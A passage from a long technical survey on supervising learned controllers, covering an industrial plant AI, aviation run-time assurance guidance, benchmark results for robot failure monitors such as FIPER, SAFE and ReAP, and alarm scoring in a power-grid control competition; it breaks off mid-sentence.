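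This is a long record for a learned controller in direct charge of industrial equipment, but it contains little evidence about handovers. Nobody had to take over during the first 35 days, and later accounts do not report how often operators or interlocks intervened. Yokogawa also sells the technology. Its 2023 announcement says the same model could stay in use after plant modifications, but Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* says a new version started running in April 2022 after a maintenance shutdown, so it is unclear how much change any single version had to handle.

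The plant's staff also described a problem that written limits do not solve. During the 35-day test, operators phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The AI was apparently working well, but an operator cannot easily tell whether an unfamiliar action is a clever solution or the start of a failure. After four years, the operators have presumably also had much less practice adjusting the valves themselves.

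### What external limits miss

A controller can make poor decisions without breaking any listed limit. The Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus in Austin hit nothing, so a filter that only kept it a safe distance from other objects would not have intervened. The tank controller could hold the level steady and still produce an unusable product. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that related work focuses mainly on immediate safety, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. It proposes an additional check on whether each high-level command leaves the vehicle able to complete its mission within its remaining budget.

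Engineers can add more limits as they discover problems, but each new limit must depend on something the system can measure. The rule "Stop for school buses with their lights flashing" is easy to write, but to enforce it, the decision module must recognize the bus and its lights, which may require another neural network with its own implicit envelope.

The decision module may also make the same mistakes as the controller if it uses the same camera or the same kind of network. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that duplicating learned components leaves a system vulnerable to shared faults, and recommends using different algorithms or sensors. A separate sensor does not guarantee safety either. The lidar-based braking program that Terrosi and colleagues tested failed to prevent many crashes.

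*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the safety guarantee holds only if the backup and the decision module both run in every control cycle. An operating system fault that crashes either of them removes the protection, even if the backup is correct.

### What aviation guidance asks for

The aviation industry has strong reasons to enforce limits from outside the learned controller. For commercial aircraft, regulators set the threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure at one in a billion per flight hour. Testing cannot realistically demonstrate a rate that low, since 1,000 aircraft flying without a break would take 114 years to complete a billion hours.

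ASTM wrote its standard mainly for unmanned aircraft, first published it in 2017, and lists the 2021 edition as active. Under the standard, designers must define an outer bound that the aircraft must not cross and an inner threshold that triggers the backup, like the 4-meter and 3.60-meter levels in the tank. They must also account for every delay between the first sensor reading and the end of the recovery.

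The standard recommends specifying an acceptable false alarm rate and preventing frequent switching between controllers, which can confuse people. It says designers should not use run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed controller. Developers who follow the standard may be able to update the learned part after certification with fewer changes to the approval.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing broader requirements. EASA (2026) asks for evidence that an AI system performs safely within its declared operational domain, and for monitoring after it enters service. It also asks for a workable human role that includes training, alerts, override and recovery, and says that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. The questions it suggests for regulators include whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations.

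Much of this is still under development. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026, it published a draft concept paper that it says extends its guidance to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation whose human user may be remote or absent. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the agency was moving toward rules specific to aviation.

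A developer following this guidance still has to define the operational domain, first for the whole system and then for the neural networks inside it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that this remains a key challenge in using EASA's framework.

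## Tests of monitors that learn only from normal operation

Engineers can enforce only the limits they have thought of and can measure. Another kind of monitor learns what normal operation looks like from recordings of successful runs, without needing any recorded failures, and raises an alarm when something departs from normal.

Researchers have mostly tested these monitors on robot arms that learned their tasks from human demonstrations. The monitors usually do better than guessing, but they often mistake an unfamiliar situation for an unsafe one.

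### How the monitors compute their scores

Each monitor computes its score from recent observations or actions, and engineers usually set the alarm threshold by conformal prediction on successful runs.

One score comes from an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same task with some random difference, such as the order of the examples. The networks should choose similar actions in situations where the training data make clear what to do. Training doesn't force them to agree in other situations, so disagreement is a sign that they haven't learned what to do. A simple score is the average of ‖aᵢ − aⱼ‖² over all pairs of networks, where aᵢ is the action that network i chooses.

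Many recent robot policies produce an action by starting from random numbers and adjusting them in small steps. Two networks that can both do the task may finish with different but equally good actions, so a difference between their final actions is not always a sign of uncertainty. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) therefore compare the adjustments. Their score, velocity-field disagreement (VFD), measures how differently the networks would adjust the same numbers at each step, and gives later steps more weight.

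Other monitors use the policy's features, the list of numbers into which it compresses each observation. PCA-kmeans sorts the features from normal operation into 64 clusters and measures how far a new observation's features are from the nearest cluster center. logpZO, a density-based monitor, trains an extra network to convert familiar features into numbers that follow a bell curve around zero. Unfamiliar features tend to produce numbers further from zero, so the score is the sum of their squares.

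Random network distillation (RND) uses a network g with fixed random weights and trains a second network f to match g's outputs on observations from successful runs. The score for an observation o is the error ‖f(o) − g(o)‖, which should be larger for unfamiliar observations because f was not trained on them.

A monitor can also sample many possible actions for the same observation and measure their spread. Variance is a poor measure because it can be high simply when a robot could pass an obstacle on either the left or the right. Römer and colleagues instead use a score called action-chunk entropy (ACE). It divides space into cells, finds the share p of sampled positions in each cell, and computes −Σ p log₂ p. If half the samples fall in one cell on the left and half in one cell on the right, the entropy is 1 bit, however far apart the cells are. If the samples spread evenly over eight neighboring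 cells, it is 3 bits.

The last signal is inconsistency between successive plans. A policy might plan 16 steps, carry out eight and then plan again, so the two plans overlap for eight steps. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduced a score called STAC, which uses many sampled plans each time to measure how much their distribution over the shared steps has changed. A robot that keeps switching between going left and going right gets a high score. But the score can also rise when a robot commits to one of several good options.

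### Unfamiliar and unsafe situations

Feature distance, density and RND all measure novelty, but an operator needs to know about failure. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared nine scores in a project called FAIL-Detect. Its results and those of Agia and colleagues and Römer and colleagues show how often novelty occurs without failure, or failure without novelty. For each task in the table, the researchers ran a policy in its usual conditions and then in altered ones.

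| Task | What changed | Usual conditions: runs that failed | Altered conditions: runs that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a can | Camera position | 2% | 84% | Xu and colleagues |
| Passing a hammer between two arms | Camera position | 15% | 63% | Xu and colleagues |
| Assembling a tool frame | Camera position | 23% | 53% | Xu and colleagues |
| Folding a towel (real robot) | Crumpled towel, new object nearby | 4% | 58% | Xu and colleagues |
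| Closing a box | Size of the box | 9% | 41% | Agia and colleagues |
| Sorting blocks | Block sizes, target positions | 11% | 57% | Römer and colleagues |
| Stacking blocks | Block sizes, target position | 40% | 36% | Römer and colleagues |
| Pushing a T-shaped object | Size and shape of the object | 60% | 29% | Römer and colleagues |

In five of the eight tasks, the robot succeeded in more than half of the altered runs. It failed in as many as 60% of runs under usual conditions.

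Suppose a perfect novelty detector flagged every altered run and no others. In the block-sorting test, which had 100 unaltered runs and 300 altered ones, it would catch about 129 of the 140 failures but raise false alarms on 171 of the 260 successes. Researchers often report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing scores 50% on this measure, and the perfect novelty detector would score 63% on sorting, 59% on stacking and 56% on pushing the T. A real monitor can do better, partly because a run that starts normally may drift into unfamiliar states before it fails.

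Some real monitors behaved much like the imaginary one. In the box-closing test, Agia and colleagues tried three monitors based on feature distance, and all three flagged every successful run in altered conditions. The one that used the policy's own features also missed 75% of the failures in usual conditions, though this figure is rough because few of those runs failed. STAC, which checks whether the robot's plans stay consistent rather than whether a scene is familiar, caught 99% of the failures in altered conditions and raised no alarm on 93% of the successes.

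STAC often misses failures in which the robot's behavior stays consistent. When the researchers chose changes that mostly made the robot stall or drift off course, STAC caught only 44% of the failures. Their full monitor, Sentinel, therefore adds a vision-language model that uses video to assess whether the robot is making progress. The combination caught 93% of these failures and raised the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points.

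Xu and colleagues' tests on real robots show that the line between success and failure can be unclear. With thresholds set in familiar scenes, most scores performed worse in new scenes, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Many of those runs were slow or jerky, and Xu and colleagues suggest that perhaps they should count as failures. An operator might want to know when a robot is struggling, but probably less urgently than when it is about to drop something.

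Setting a separate threshold for each new scene improved the results, but this requires successful runs from that scene, so the robot must first work there without a properly set monitor.

A monitor may also miss a change that appears late or barely affects its score. In a rope-folding test, Römer and colleagues rotated the rope about its own axis, which changed how it bent. The first camera images looked normal, and the difference appeared only after the robot had put down one end and the rope moved back. Xu and colleagues found that their learned scores sometimes depended more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images.

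### How the monitors compare on the same tasks

FIPER, the monitor that Römer and colleagues built in 2025, raises an alarm only when both RND and ACE exceed their thresholds. They compared it with RND alone, ACE alone and four older monitors on 1,540 runs of five tasks. Three tasks were simulated, with 300 to 800 runs each, and two used real robots, with 20 runs each. The averages below give each task equal weight. The last column shows the average time of the alarm when the monitor caught a failure, as a share of the longest allowed run.

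| Monitor | Failures caught | Successes with a false alarm | Balanced accuracy | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-kmeans | 99% | 76% | 61% | 9% |
| logpZO | 55% | 16% | 69% | 35% |
| RND on actions | 43% | 20% | 62% | 34% |
| STAC | 52% | 17% | 68% | 42% |
| RND on observations | 89% | 55% | 67% | 18% |
| ACE | 92% | 44% | 74% | 25% |
| FIPER | 92% | 35% | 78% | 30% |

Requiring both signals reduced false alarms without reducing the share of failures caught. When Römer and colleagues let either signal trigger an alarm and kept the same type of threshold, the monitor caught every failure but flagged 95% of successful runs. All the table's figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers gave each monitor the settings that worked best on these same test runs.

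STAC's result shows how much such settings matter. Agia and colleagues reported a balanced accuracy above 90% for STAC on the T-pushing task, but Römer and colleagues got 71% using recordings from that work. One difference is that Agia and colleagues added up the scores over the whole run, while Römer and colleagues added up only recent scores. Failed runs tend to last longer, so their totals are higher even if nothing unusual happens at any particular moment. Römer and colleagues concluded that adding up scores over the whole run detects failures mainly by their length, which is little use for an early warning.

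In the FAIL-Detect tests, choosing the best score separately for each setting gave an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. An engineer would have to choose one score in advance, and so should expect somewhat lower accuracy. The score logpZO, designed by Xu and colleagues, was the most consistent. They left out ensembles because of the computation required and because earlier work had found RND more effective.

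The 2026 tests of VFD weaken both reasons. They covered simulated tasks and three real ones, such as putting a toy brick in a drawer, and most of the policies were large, multi-task ones. VFD, using an ensemble of just two networks, reached a balanced accuracy of 72%, compared with 64% for logpZO and 61% for ACE. It raised no alarm in 81% of successful runs, compared with 58% for logpZO and 54% for RND. These averages imply that VFD caught about 63% of failures and logpZO about 70%, so VFD's higher balanced accuracy came from raising fewer false alarms.

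On the real robots, the second network added 89 milliseconds to each decision, making it take about 1.5 times as long. Four networks raised balanced accuracy from 73% to 78%, but decisions took about 2.5 times as long. Engineers can also make a substitute for the second network by adding small random changes to the first one's weights. This substitute had a balanced accuracy of 68% and added 29 milliseconds to each decision.

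A monitor may do much worse on a new task. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) tested older monitors on both familiar and held-out tasks, using a policy that succeeded in 51% of runs. The best novelty detector compared the policy's internal features with the most similar stored examples.

| Monitor | Balanced accuracy, familiar tasks | Balanced accuracy, held-back tasks |
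|---|---|---|
| Similarity to stored examples | 76% | 64% |
| Distance adjusted for normal variation | 67% | 51% |
| logpZO | 66% | 55% |
| PCA-kmeans | 53% | 49% |
| RND | 53% | 51% |

Most of these monitors did little better than guessing on the held-back tasks. This matters for general-purpose robots because their users will keep giving them new tasks.

No signal performs best in every test. In the FIPER tests, RND on observations gave earlier alarms than ACE but was less accurate. Liu and colleagues, testing other policies in 2026, found roughly the reverse, with novelty detectors often more accurate but later to warn than monitors of action uncertainty. An engineer would therefore have to test several monitors on the actual machine, and probably again after retraining its controller.

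### Whether the alarms left time to act

All the alarm times above count from the start of the run, and none of the tests measured lead time. A run usually counted as a failure if the robot had not finished by a time limit. An alarm 30% of the way through might therefore come well before or well after the robot's mistake.

Römer and colleagues proposed a measure that gives more credit for catching failures early. It is the same as balanced accuracy, except that a failure caught at time t, in a run with a time limit of T, counts as 1 − t/T instead of 1. FIPER scored 0.65, the best of the seven monitors, but a monitor that always raised an alarm immediately, or never raised one, would score 0.5.

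Many alarms seem to come at the moment of failure. Xu and colleagues describe scores that jump as a part slips out of the gripper or a hammer falls between two arms. An alarm at that point can stop the robot from continuing with an empty hand, but it comes too late to prevent the drop. Agia and colleagues state that Sentinel aims to detect failures as they occur, not to predict them. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a doctoral thesis with a chapter on Sentinel, Agia (2026) describes the goal more ambitiously as detecting "impending failures".

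Some alarms came even later, after a successful run would normally have ended. In one FAIL-Detect task, placing a square nut on a peg, successful runs took 151 steps on average, but STAC's average alarm came at step 352. Using a threshold that varied during the run lowered that average to step 119. On the can task, the same change moved the alarm only from step 384 to step 306, although a successful run took 116 steps.

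Computing time also reduces lead time. In Xu and colleagues' tests, each check took 1.45 seconds with STAC and about 0.04 seconds with logpZO, so they left STAC out of the tests on real robots. The vision-language model in Sentinel took 14 seconds on average to respond, whereas the driver in the earlier roadworks example had 5.5 seconds in total.

None of these tests included an operator whose job was to take over after an alarm. This may matter little for a robot arm on a bench, because the alarm can stop the arm and a person can look at the problem later. The monitor only has to raise the alarm early enough for the arm to stop. The results are much less informative about machines that cannot safely stop at once and need a person to take control while they are moving.

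Using VFD to warn people before a task begins may be more promising. Römer and colleagues computed VFD from the first observations of each task and found that tasks with higher scores tended to have lower success rates. The rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, ranged from 0.44 to 0.71 across three policies. A robot could use this score to ask for help before it moves, when there is no time pressure. The researchers caution that some tasks may look simple but still be hard, for example because objects touch in complicated ways.

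### What staged failures can show

Staged tests are good at exposing bad monitors. If a monitor flags every successful run after the size of a box changes, an engineer can reject it without waiting for a real accident. Running several monitors on the same recordings also compares them fairly, at least for that robot and those changes.

These tests are much less informative about how often a monitor will miss failures in service. When Agia and colleagues tested Sentinel on a real robot pushing a chair under a table, the monitor caught all 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successful runs. This is encouraging, but a monitor that misses a quarter of failures would still have about a 6% chance of catching all 10.

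The researchers also chose which changes to make. They moved cameras, resized blocks and crumpled towels. A monitor may work well on those changes but miss the ones that cause failures in service. Failures in usual conditions are probably better evidence because nobody staged them, but a good controller produces few. In the can test, 1,000 runs in usual conditions contained only about 20 failures.

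Staged tests also understate the false-alarm problem described earlier, because they include so many failures. If FIPER kept its average detection and false-alarm rates on a robot that failed once in 1,000 runs, it would raise about 380 false alarms for every true one. The ratio might be lower in practice, because everyday runs would usually resemble the calibration runs more closely than these test runs did.

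Engineers can measure false alarms fairly easily by letting a monitor run silently on a working machine. About 3,000 successful runs without a false alarm would show, with 95% confidence, that the false alarm rate is below 0.1%. Measuring missed failures takes much longer, because the same machine would fail only about three times in 3,000 runs.

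## Tests of models trained on a controller's past errors

In introspective failure prediction, developers run a controller, record where it goes wrong, and train a second model to predict such errors from the scene, the controller's internal activity or its recent behavior. The recorded errors provide examples of which surprises are dangerous, which a monitor trained only on successful runs lacks.

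In recent robot tests, the best of these predictors raised alarms earlier than monitors that used no failure data, but it was not always more accurate. All of them did worse on new tasks.

### An early test on driving data

In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) described what they believed was the first attempt to predict the failures of an automated driving model. They had about 150,000 short video sequences from a car in Switzerland, along with the human driver's speed and steering. They divided the data into three equal parts and worked in four steps.

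1. They trained a driving network on the first part. It takes four video frames and the car's recent speed and steering, and outputs a speed and a steering wheel angle.
2. They ran this network on the second part and compared its outputs with what the human driver did.
3. They trained a predictor to classify each scene as safe or hazardous. A scene was hazardous if the network would fail at any moment from the present to two seconds ahead.
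4. They tested both models on the third part.

The network failed at a given moment if:

|a − â| ≥ Tₐ or |s − ŝ| ≥ Tₛ

Here a and s are the driver's steering wheel angle and speed, â and ŝ are the network's, and Tₐ and Tₛ are limits that the engineer chooses. The predictor needs separate data because a network makes unusually few errors on its own training examples, which would make it look more reliable than it is.

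The researchers then calculated what would happen if a person drove through the scenes that the predictor rated most hazardous. This worked better than handing over at regular intervals or when the driving network was most uncertain. With a person driving 25% of the time, the predictor improved safety over regular handovers by 19% when an error of 5 degrees or 2 km/h counted as a failure, and by 154% when the limits were 10 degrees and 5 km/h. If these figures compare the numbers of remaining failures, about 63% and 30% of failures remained with the predictor, against 75% with regular handovers.

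These results are mainly of historical interest. The driving network had no route information, so the test often counted it as failing at intersections because it predicted a different turn from the driver's. The network also never controlled the car, so its errors could not compound. The person could not fail, because the test defined correct driving as whatever the person did. The two-second horizon is also short, since the driver in the earlier roadworks example needed 3.5 seconds.

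Takeovers by safety drivers would be more realistic labels, once developers had filtered out the casual ones.

### Learning from approvals and overrides

A robot can also learn from its supervisors where it needs help. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) studies competence-aware systems, which choose a level of human involvement for each action. Its example has four levels: a person performs the action, the robot asks for approval first, the robot acts while a person watches and can override it, or the robot acts alone. The system uses past approvals, refusals and overrides to estimate how people will respond in each situation. It then picks the level with the lowest expected penalty, which includes the burden on the person.

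Suppose people approve half of a robot's requests to open closed doors and refuse the other half. If the robot registers only that a door is closed, this feedback looks random. If it also considers the door's size, it may find that people always approve light doors and always refuse heavy ones. The researchers' method treats inconsistent feedback as a sign of a missing feature and searches for that feature in data the robot can already obtain. In a simulated delivery task, a robot using this method found the features it lacked and operated at a lower cost than one that could not add features.

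Training on past errors could remove some blind spots, but only when the robot's sensors record the relevant fact and people respond consistently. The system also learns what people allow, which may differ from what the robot can do. If a supervisor keeps approving a dangerous action, the system will estimate that it needs less supervision in that situation.

### Reading the controller's internal activity

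Most recent tests use vision-language-action models such as OpenVLA and π0. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for these models. Each time the model chooses an action, a small network with one or two layers computes a failure score from the numbers in the model's final layer. Developers only have to label each whole run as a success or a failure. The monitor adds less than a millisecond to each decision.

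The researchers expected this to work on new tasks because when π0-FAST, a variant of π0, was failing, its internal features moved into the same region whatever the task. In one run, the features entered this region when the robot dropped a pot. However, this pattern may partly reflect one common type of failure, in which the arm became unstable and moved out of the camera's view. On a real robot with more varied tasks, the features from failures and successes did not separate clearly.

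The simulated tests covered four combinations of model and benchmark. For the real-world test, the researchers recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks. They held out some tasks from training each time, such as three of the 13. One simulator stopped successful runs early but let failed ones continue to the time limit, so a monitor could have scored perfectly just by counting steps. To prevent this, the researchers compared all runs of a task at the same length.

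The table shows how often a randomly chosen failure got a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing would give 50%.

| Monitor | Simulation, familiar tasks | Simulation, new tasks | Real robot, familiar tasks | Real robot, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 81% | 78% | 87% | 64% |
| Similarity to stored examples | 81% | 74% | 80% | 60% |
| logpZO | 80% | 71% | 64% | 52% |
| RND | 75% | 66% | 62% | 46% |
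| PCA-kmeans | 64% | 58% | 52% | 50% |

SAFE did best on new tasks, but on the real robot its performance was closer to chance than to perfect, and its lead was small compared with the variation between different choices of held-out tasks. The researchers adapted the other monitors to learn from failures too, so the table compares ways of using failure data and does not show how much the data help.

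Gu and colleagues set SAFE's alarm thresholds using successful runs of familiar tasks. On new tasks, SAFE exceeded its false alarm limit in three of the five test settings.

### Predicting the result of an action

A scene can look normal just before a robot does something harmful, so ReAP, which Liu and colleagues published in October 2026, evaluates the robot's next actions as well as the current scene. A detector rates the risk in the current camera images. A predictor uses those images and the proposed actions, usually the next 10 steps, to estimate how the detector would represent the scene afterward. The detector then rates that predicted scene, and ReAP raises an alarm if either rating crosses its threshold.

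The researchers tested ReAP with four policies in simulation. In the two settings that used a ten-task benchmark, they trained it on 300 runs and tested it on 150 others. The table shows results averaged over all four policies. The time-weighted score, described above, rewards early alarms and has a baseline of 0.5.

| Monitor | Learns from failures? | Balanced accuracy | Time-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
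| ReAP | Yes | 80% | 0.71 |
| FIPER | No | 77% | 0.61 |
| RND | No | 73% | 0.63 |
| SAFE | Yes | 70% | 0.63 |

FIPER's balanced accuracy was higher than ReAP's with three of the four policies, though only slightly with π0, and much lower with the fourth. ReAP had the higher time-weighted score with all four. ReAP's predictions depended on the proposed actions. When the researchers replaced these with actions from another run of the same task, its balanced accuracy with OpenVLA fell from 76% to 67%.

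ReAP's false alarm rate varied greatly between policies. In one test with OpenVLA, it caught 62 of 75 failures but raised false alarms on 21 of 75 successes. With π0, it caught 51 of 60 failures and raised false alarms on 3 of 90 successes. Using two alarms also weakens any statistical limit on false alarms, because if each raises them on at most 5% of successful runs, the two together could do so on up to 10%.

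Liu and colleagues also ran ReAP on a real two-armed robot. ReAP's balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking up cubes. Each task had 40 test runs, so ReAP's small advantages over the best competing monitors could easily be due to chance. The predictor added 14 milliseconds to the policy's computing time of 67 milliseconds, so computing would take up little of the lead time.

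In a separate test, the researchers held out three of the 10 simulated tasks. ReAP's balanced accuracy with OpenVLA was 68% on these tasks, compared with 77% in the main test. RND, which had learned only from successes, reached 66%, and SAFE reached 65%. Failure data therefore gave little or no advantage on new tasks. The researchers also used runs of the new tasks to set the thresholds, and operators would not have such runs the first time a robot attempts a task.

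### How early the alarms came

To check SAFE's timing, Gu and colleagues had people watch recordings of failed runs and mark when they would have taken over. SAFE often raised its alarm before that point. With π0-FAST in simulation, it flagged 40% of failures after the first step. An alarm that early probably reflects how difficult the task or starting scene is for the model, because no mistake is visible yet. It could still be useful, because a person could help before the robot moves.

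However, the annotators marked some failures late. When a robot froze or kept missing an object, they waited a few seconds or a few attempts before marking a failure. If a run looked fine until time ran out, they marked the failure at the end. Both practices make SAFE's alarms look earlier than they were.

Liu and colleagues used a vision-language model to estimate when each failure began. Failed runs lasted 535 steps, and each monitor's alarm time below is an average over the failures it detected.

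| Monitor | OpenVLA: balanced accuracy | OpenVLA: alarm relative to start of failure | π0: balanced accuracy | π0: alarm relative to start of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP | 77% | 43 steps before | 87% | 24 steps before |
| SAFE | 69% | 27 steps after | 87% | 10 steps after |
| RND | 72% | 74 steps after | 87% | 24 steps after |
| FIPER | 81% | 261 steps after | 87% | 95 steps after |

This comes closer to measuring lead time than any of the tests of monitors without failure data. At 20 actions a second, 43 steps would take a robot about two seconds. That may well be enough to stop a robot arm, but it is less than the driver in the roadworks example needed. The start times are only a model's estimates, and the averages leave out missed failures, which were about a fifth of the total for ReAP.

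How developers label failed runs has a large effect on when alarms are raised. SAFE's original training treats every moment of a failed run as a failure. Liu and colleagues instead used a label that rises steadily from 0 at the start of the run to 1 at the end, and also trained SAFE with it for their comparison. With OpenVLA, this moved SAFE's average alarm from 93% of the way through a run to 64%, counting missed failures as 100%, but lowered its balanced accuracy from 80% to 69%. With its original labels, SAFE was slightly more accurate than ReAP, but its alarms came too late to be much use.

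### Too few failures to learn from

The most practical objection to this approach is that good controllers rarely fail. Gu and colleagues collected 390 failures on their real robot. A controller that fails once in 1,000 runs would need about 390,000 runs to produce that many.

Developers can collect more examples of failure by making familiar tasks slightly harder. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) did this in *SAFECAST* with contrast sets, which are new runs with small changes that leave the goal the same, such as an unrelated object in the scene or a reworded instruction. For one simulated policy, 452 ordinary training runs contained 16 failures, and 87 altered runs added 15 more. They trained a SAFE monitor and set its thresholds using both kinds of run, then tested it in changed conditions, including new objects, clutter and different lighting on a real robot.

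They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect monitor scores 1.

| Monitor | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, real robot | π0-FAST, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always raises an alarm | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFE with contrast sets (SAFECAST) | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

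Contrast sets helped in every case. But for π0 on the real robot, a monitor that always raised an alarm would have scored higher than either version, because more than half of those runs failed. The scores in the table are averages over target false alarm rates from 10% to 90%, most of which few operators would accept. At a 10% target, contrast sets raised the score for π0 on the real robot from 0.17 to 0.30, so the monitor probably still missed most failures. The researchers did not report lead times.

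Failures for training can also come from simulation. Rajaprakash and colleagues trained a monitor entirely on simulated runs and set its thresholds using altered runs on the real robot. It scored 0.52 on real runs, compared with 0.48 for a monitor that used only real data. Both scores were low, but the result suggests that a large set of simulated failures can be more useful than a small set of real ones.

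Adding more kinds of failure did not reliably help. When the researchers also varied the lighting, the table's surface and the grammar of the instructions, the monitor usually did worse than when they added only extra objects and paraphrases. They also told π0 to put a bowl anywhere except on the plate where it normally went. Its success rate fell from over 90% to between 50% and 60%, apparently because it often ignored the "except". Training on these runs, which included many failures, generally did not improve the monitor either.

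Developers therefore have to guess which changes will resemble the failures that occur in service. This probably gets harder as the controller improves, because retraining removes the failures developers know how to reproduce.

### Shared blind spots

A monitor that reads a controller's internal features can use only the distinctions those features contain. If a driving network represents an ambulance and a large white car identically, as in the earlier example, a monitor like SAFE has to give them the same score, however many failures it has learned from. Hecker and colleagues' predictor shares all but the last layers with the driving network, which creates a similar risk.

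ReAP avoids this problem by using a separate vision network. On its own, its detector had a higher balanced accuracy than SAFE with three of the four simulated policies, though with OpenVLA this depended on the labels used to train SAFE. The comparison is weak evidence about blind spots, because the monitors differ in other ways and none of the tests included objects that the controller was known to confuse. A separate network may also tell an ambulance from a car without having learned that the difference matters. It would need recorded failures involving ambulances, or something similar, to learn that.

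Independence from the controller can also create new blind spots. ReAP's two parts receive images and actions but not the written instruction, so ReAP may rate an arm that smoothly picks up the wrong fruit as successful, even if the controller's internal features contain some sign of the error.

### Updates to the controller

Retraining a controller can change what its internal features mean. Gu and colleagues had to train separate monitors for two versions of one policy, each built for a different robot, because the versions represented information differently. Training a new SAFE monitor typically takes less than a minute of computing, but collecting new runs from the updated controller, including failures, takes longer.

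ReAP is easier to transfer because it does not use the controller's features. Liu and colleagues trained it on runs from OpenVLA and then used it to monitor π0. Its balanced accuracy was 82%, compared with 87% when they trained it on π0's own runs. When they trained it on π0 and used it to monitor OpenVLA, its balanced accuracy was 68%, compared with 77% when they trained it on OpenVLA's own runs.

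This is encouraging because OpenVLA and π0 presumably differ more than successive versions of one controller usually do. However, both policies performed the same 10 tasks, and the experiment did not compare one controller before and after an update. An update can also introduce a kind of failure that does not appear in the old runs.

### Predicting when the predictor is wrong

Developers can also train another model to judge the failure predictor. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, started with a predictor that checks whether the assumptions behind a robot's decision-making still hold, and uses the results to estimate whether the robot will succeed. They then trained an assessor to estimate whether that prediction was correct. The assessor uses four facts:

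- how far the current situation is from the predictor's training examples
- how confident the predictor is
- how much of the expected total cost, such as time, the robot has already used
- how much of the task the robot has completed

The researchers tested this on a simulated robot driving to its charger and a real arm arranging nine blocks, with faults such as a noisy or failed camera. The assessor was very good at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones, even when the predictor was much worse at telling successes from failures. An operator could use such an assessor to decide how seriously to take an alarm, or when to distrust a prediction of success.

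The assessor needs its own training data, which for the simulated robot meant 13,494 samples on top of the 21,846 that Cao and colleagues used to train the predictor. Their predictor relied on designers to list the robot's assumptions and write a check for each one, and no such list exists for a learned controller. An assessor could still evaluate a different kind of predictor, such as SAFE, using distance from the training data, confidence and progress. But Cao and colleagues expected predictions to be more reliable later in a task, so the assessor may give the lowest ratings to early alarms, which leave a person the most time to act.

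## Failure warnings to operators in power grid control

Failure warnings are more likely to help power grid operators than drivers. A driver may have only a few seconds to respond to an alarm, while an overload on a high-voltage grid can take tens of minutes to become a blackout, and trained operators are already in the control room. Researchers can also test the warnings in a simulator, where a controller can cause thousands of blackouts without harming anyone.

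In a 2021 competition, the two best controllers gave a usable warning before about half of their failures. Researchers have since trained models to predict failures, but the main trial with grid operators tested a planning tool rather than an alarm.

### The simulated grid

In 2019, RTE, the company that runs France's high-voltage grid, started a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. Most of them use RTE's open-source simulator, Grid2Op. Each controller, called an agent, runs the grid in five-minute steps. Some agents are neural networks trained by trial and error, while others rely partly or entirely on written rules.

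*Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) explains that nobody can direct power from a particular power station to a particular town. Electricity spreads over the available lines according to physics, so an agent has to reroute it indirectly. The agent can switch a line on or off or rearrange the connections inside a substation, both of which cost almost nothing. It can also change how much power stations produce, but this is expensive.

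Suppose three identical lines each carry 80 megawatts into a city and can safely carry 100. If one line fails, the other two have to carry 120 each. The simulator disconnects a line that stays overloaded for too long, such as 15 minutes, so it could soon disconnect both of these too. If any consumer loses power, the simulator counts it as a blackout and ends the run.

The 2021 competition used a grid of 36 substations with more than 70,000 possible switching actions. An automated opponent disconnected a line about once a day, at random times, for two to eight hours. The agents got no notice of these attacks.

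### How the competition scored alarms

*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the competition's main new feature, an alarm that agents could send when they had little confidence in their own actions. Each alarm identified one of three areas of the grid.

The organizers used an attention budget in place of a real operator. The budget fell by 1 with each alarm and otherwise rose by 1.5 a day, up to a maximum of 3. An agent needed at least 1 to send an alarm, so starting from a full budget, it could send three in a row but then had to wait 16 hours before the next.

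An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout. The organizers judged that an operator could not study the problem in less than 10 minutes, and that an alarm more than an hour ahead was not selective enough. They set the ideal warning time at 35 minutes.

An agent that avoided a blackout received 100 alarm points for that run, and one that failed without a valid alarm received −200. For a blackout with a valid alarm, the paper prints this formula:

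score = 100 × (1 − |35 − m| / 25) × F

Here m is the number of minutes between the alarm and the blackout. F is 1 if the alarm identified the right area and 0.67 if it did not.

The published scores do not fit this formula. In one run, the winning agent's best alarm came 40 minutes before the blackout and scored 64. The formula gives 80 if the area was right and about 53 if it was wrong. Squaring the time term, and taking F as two-thirds, gives the published score:

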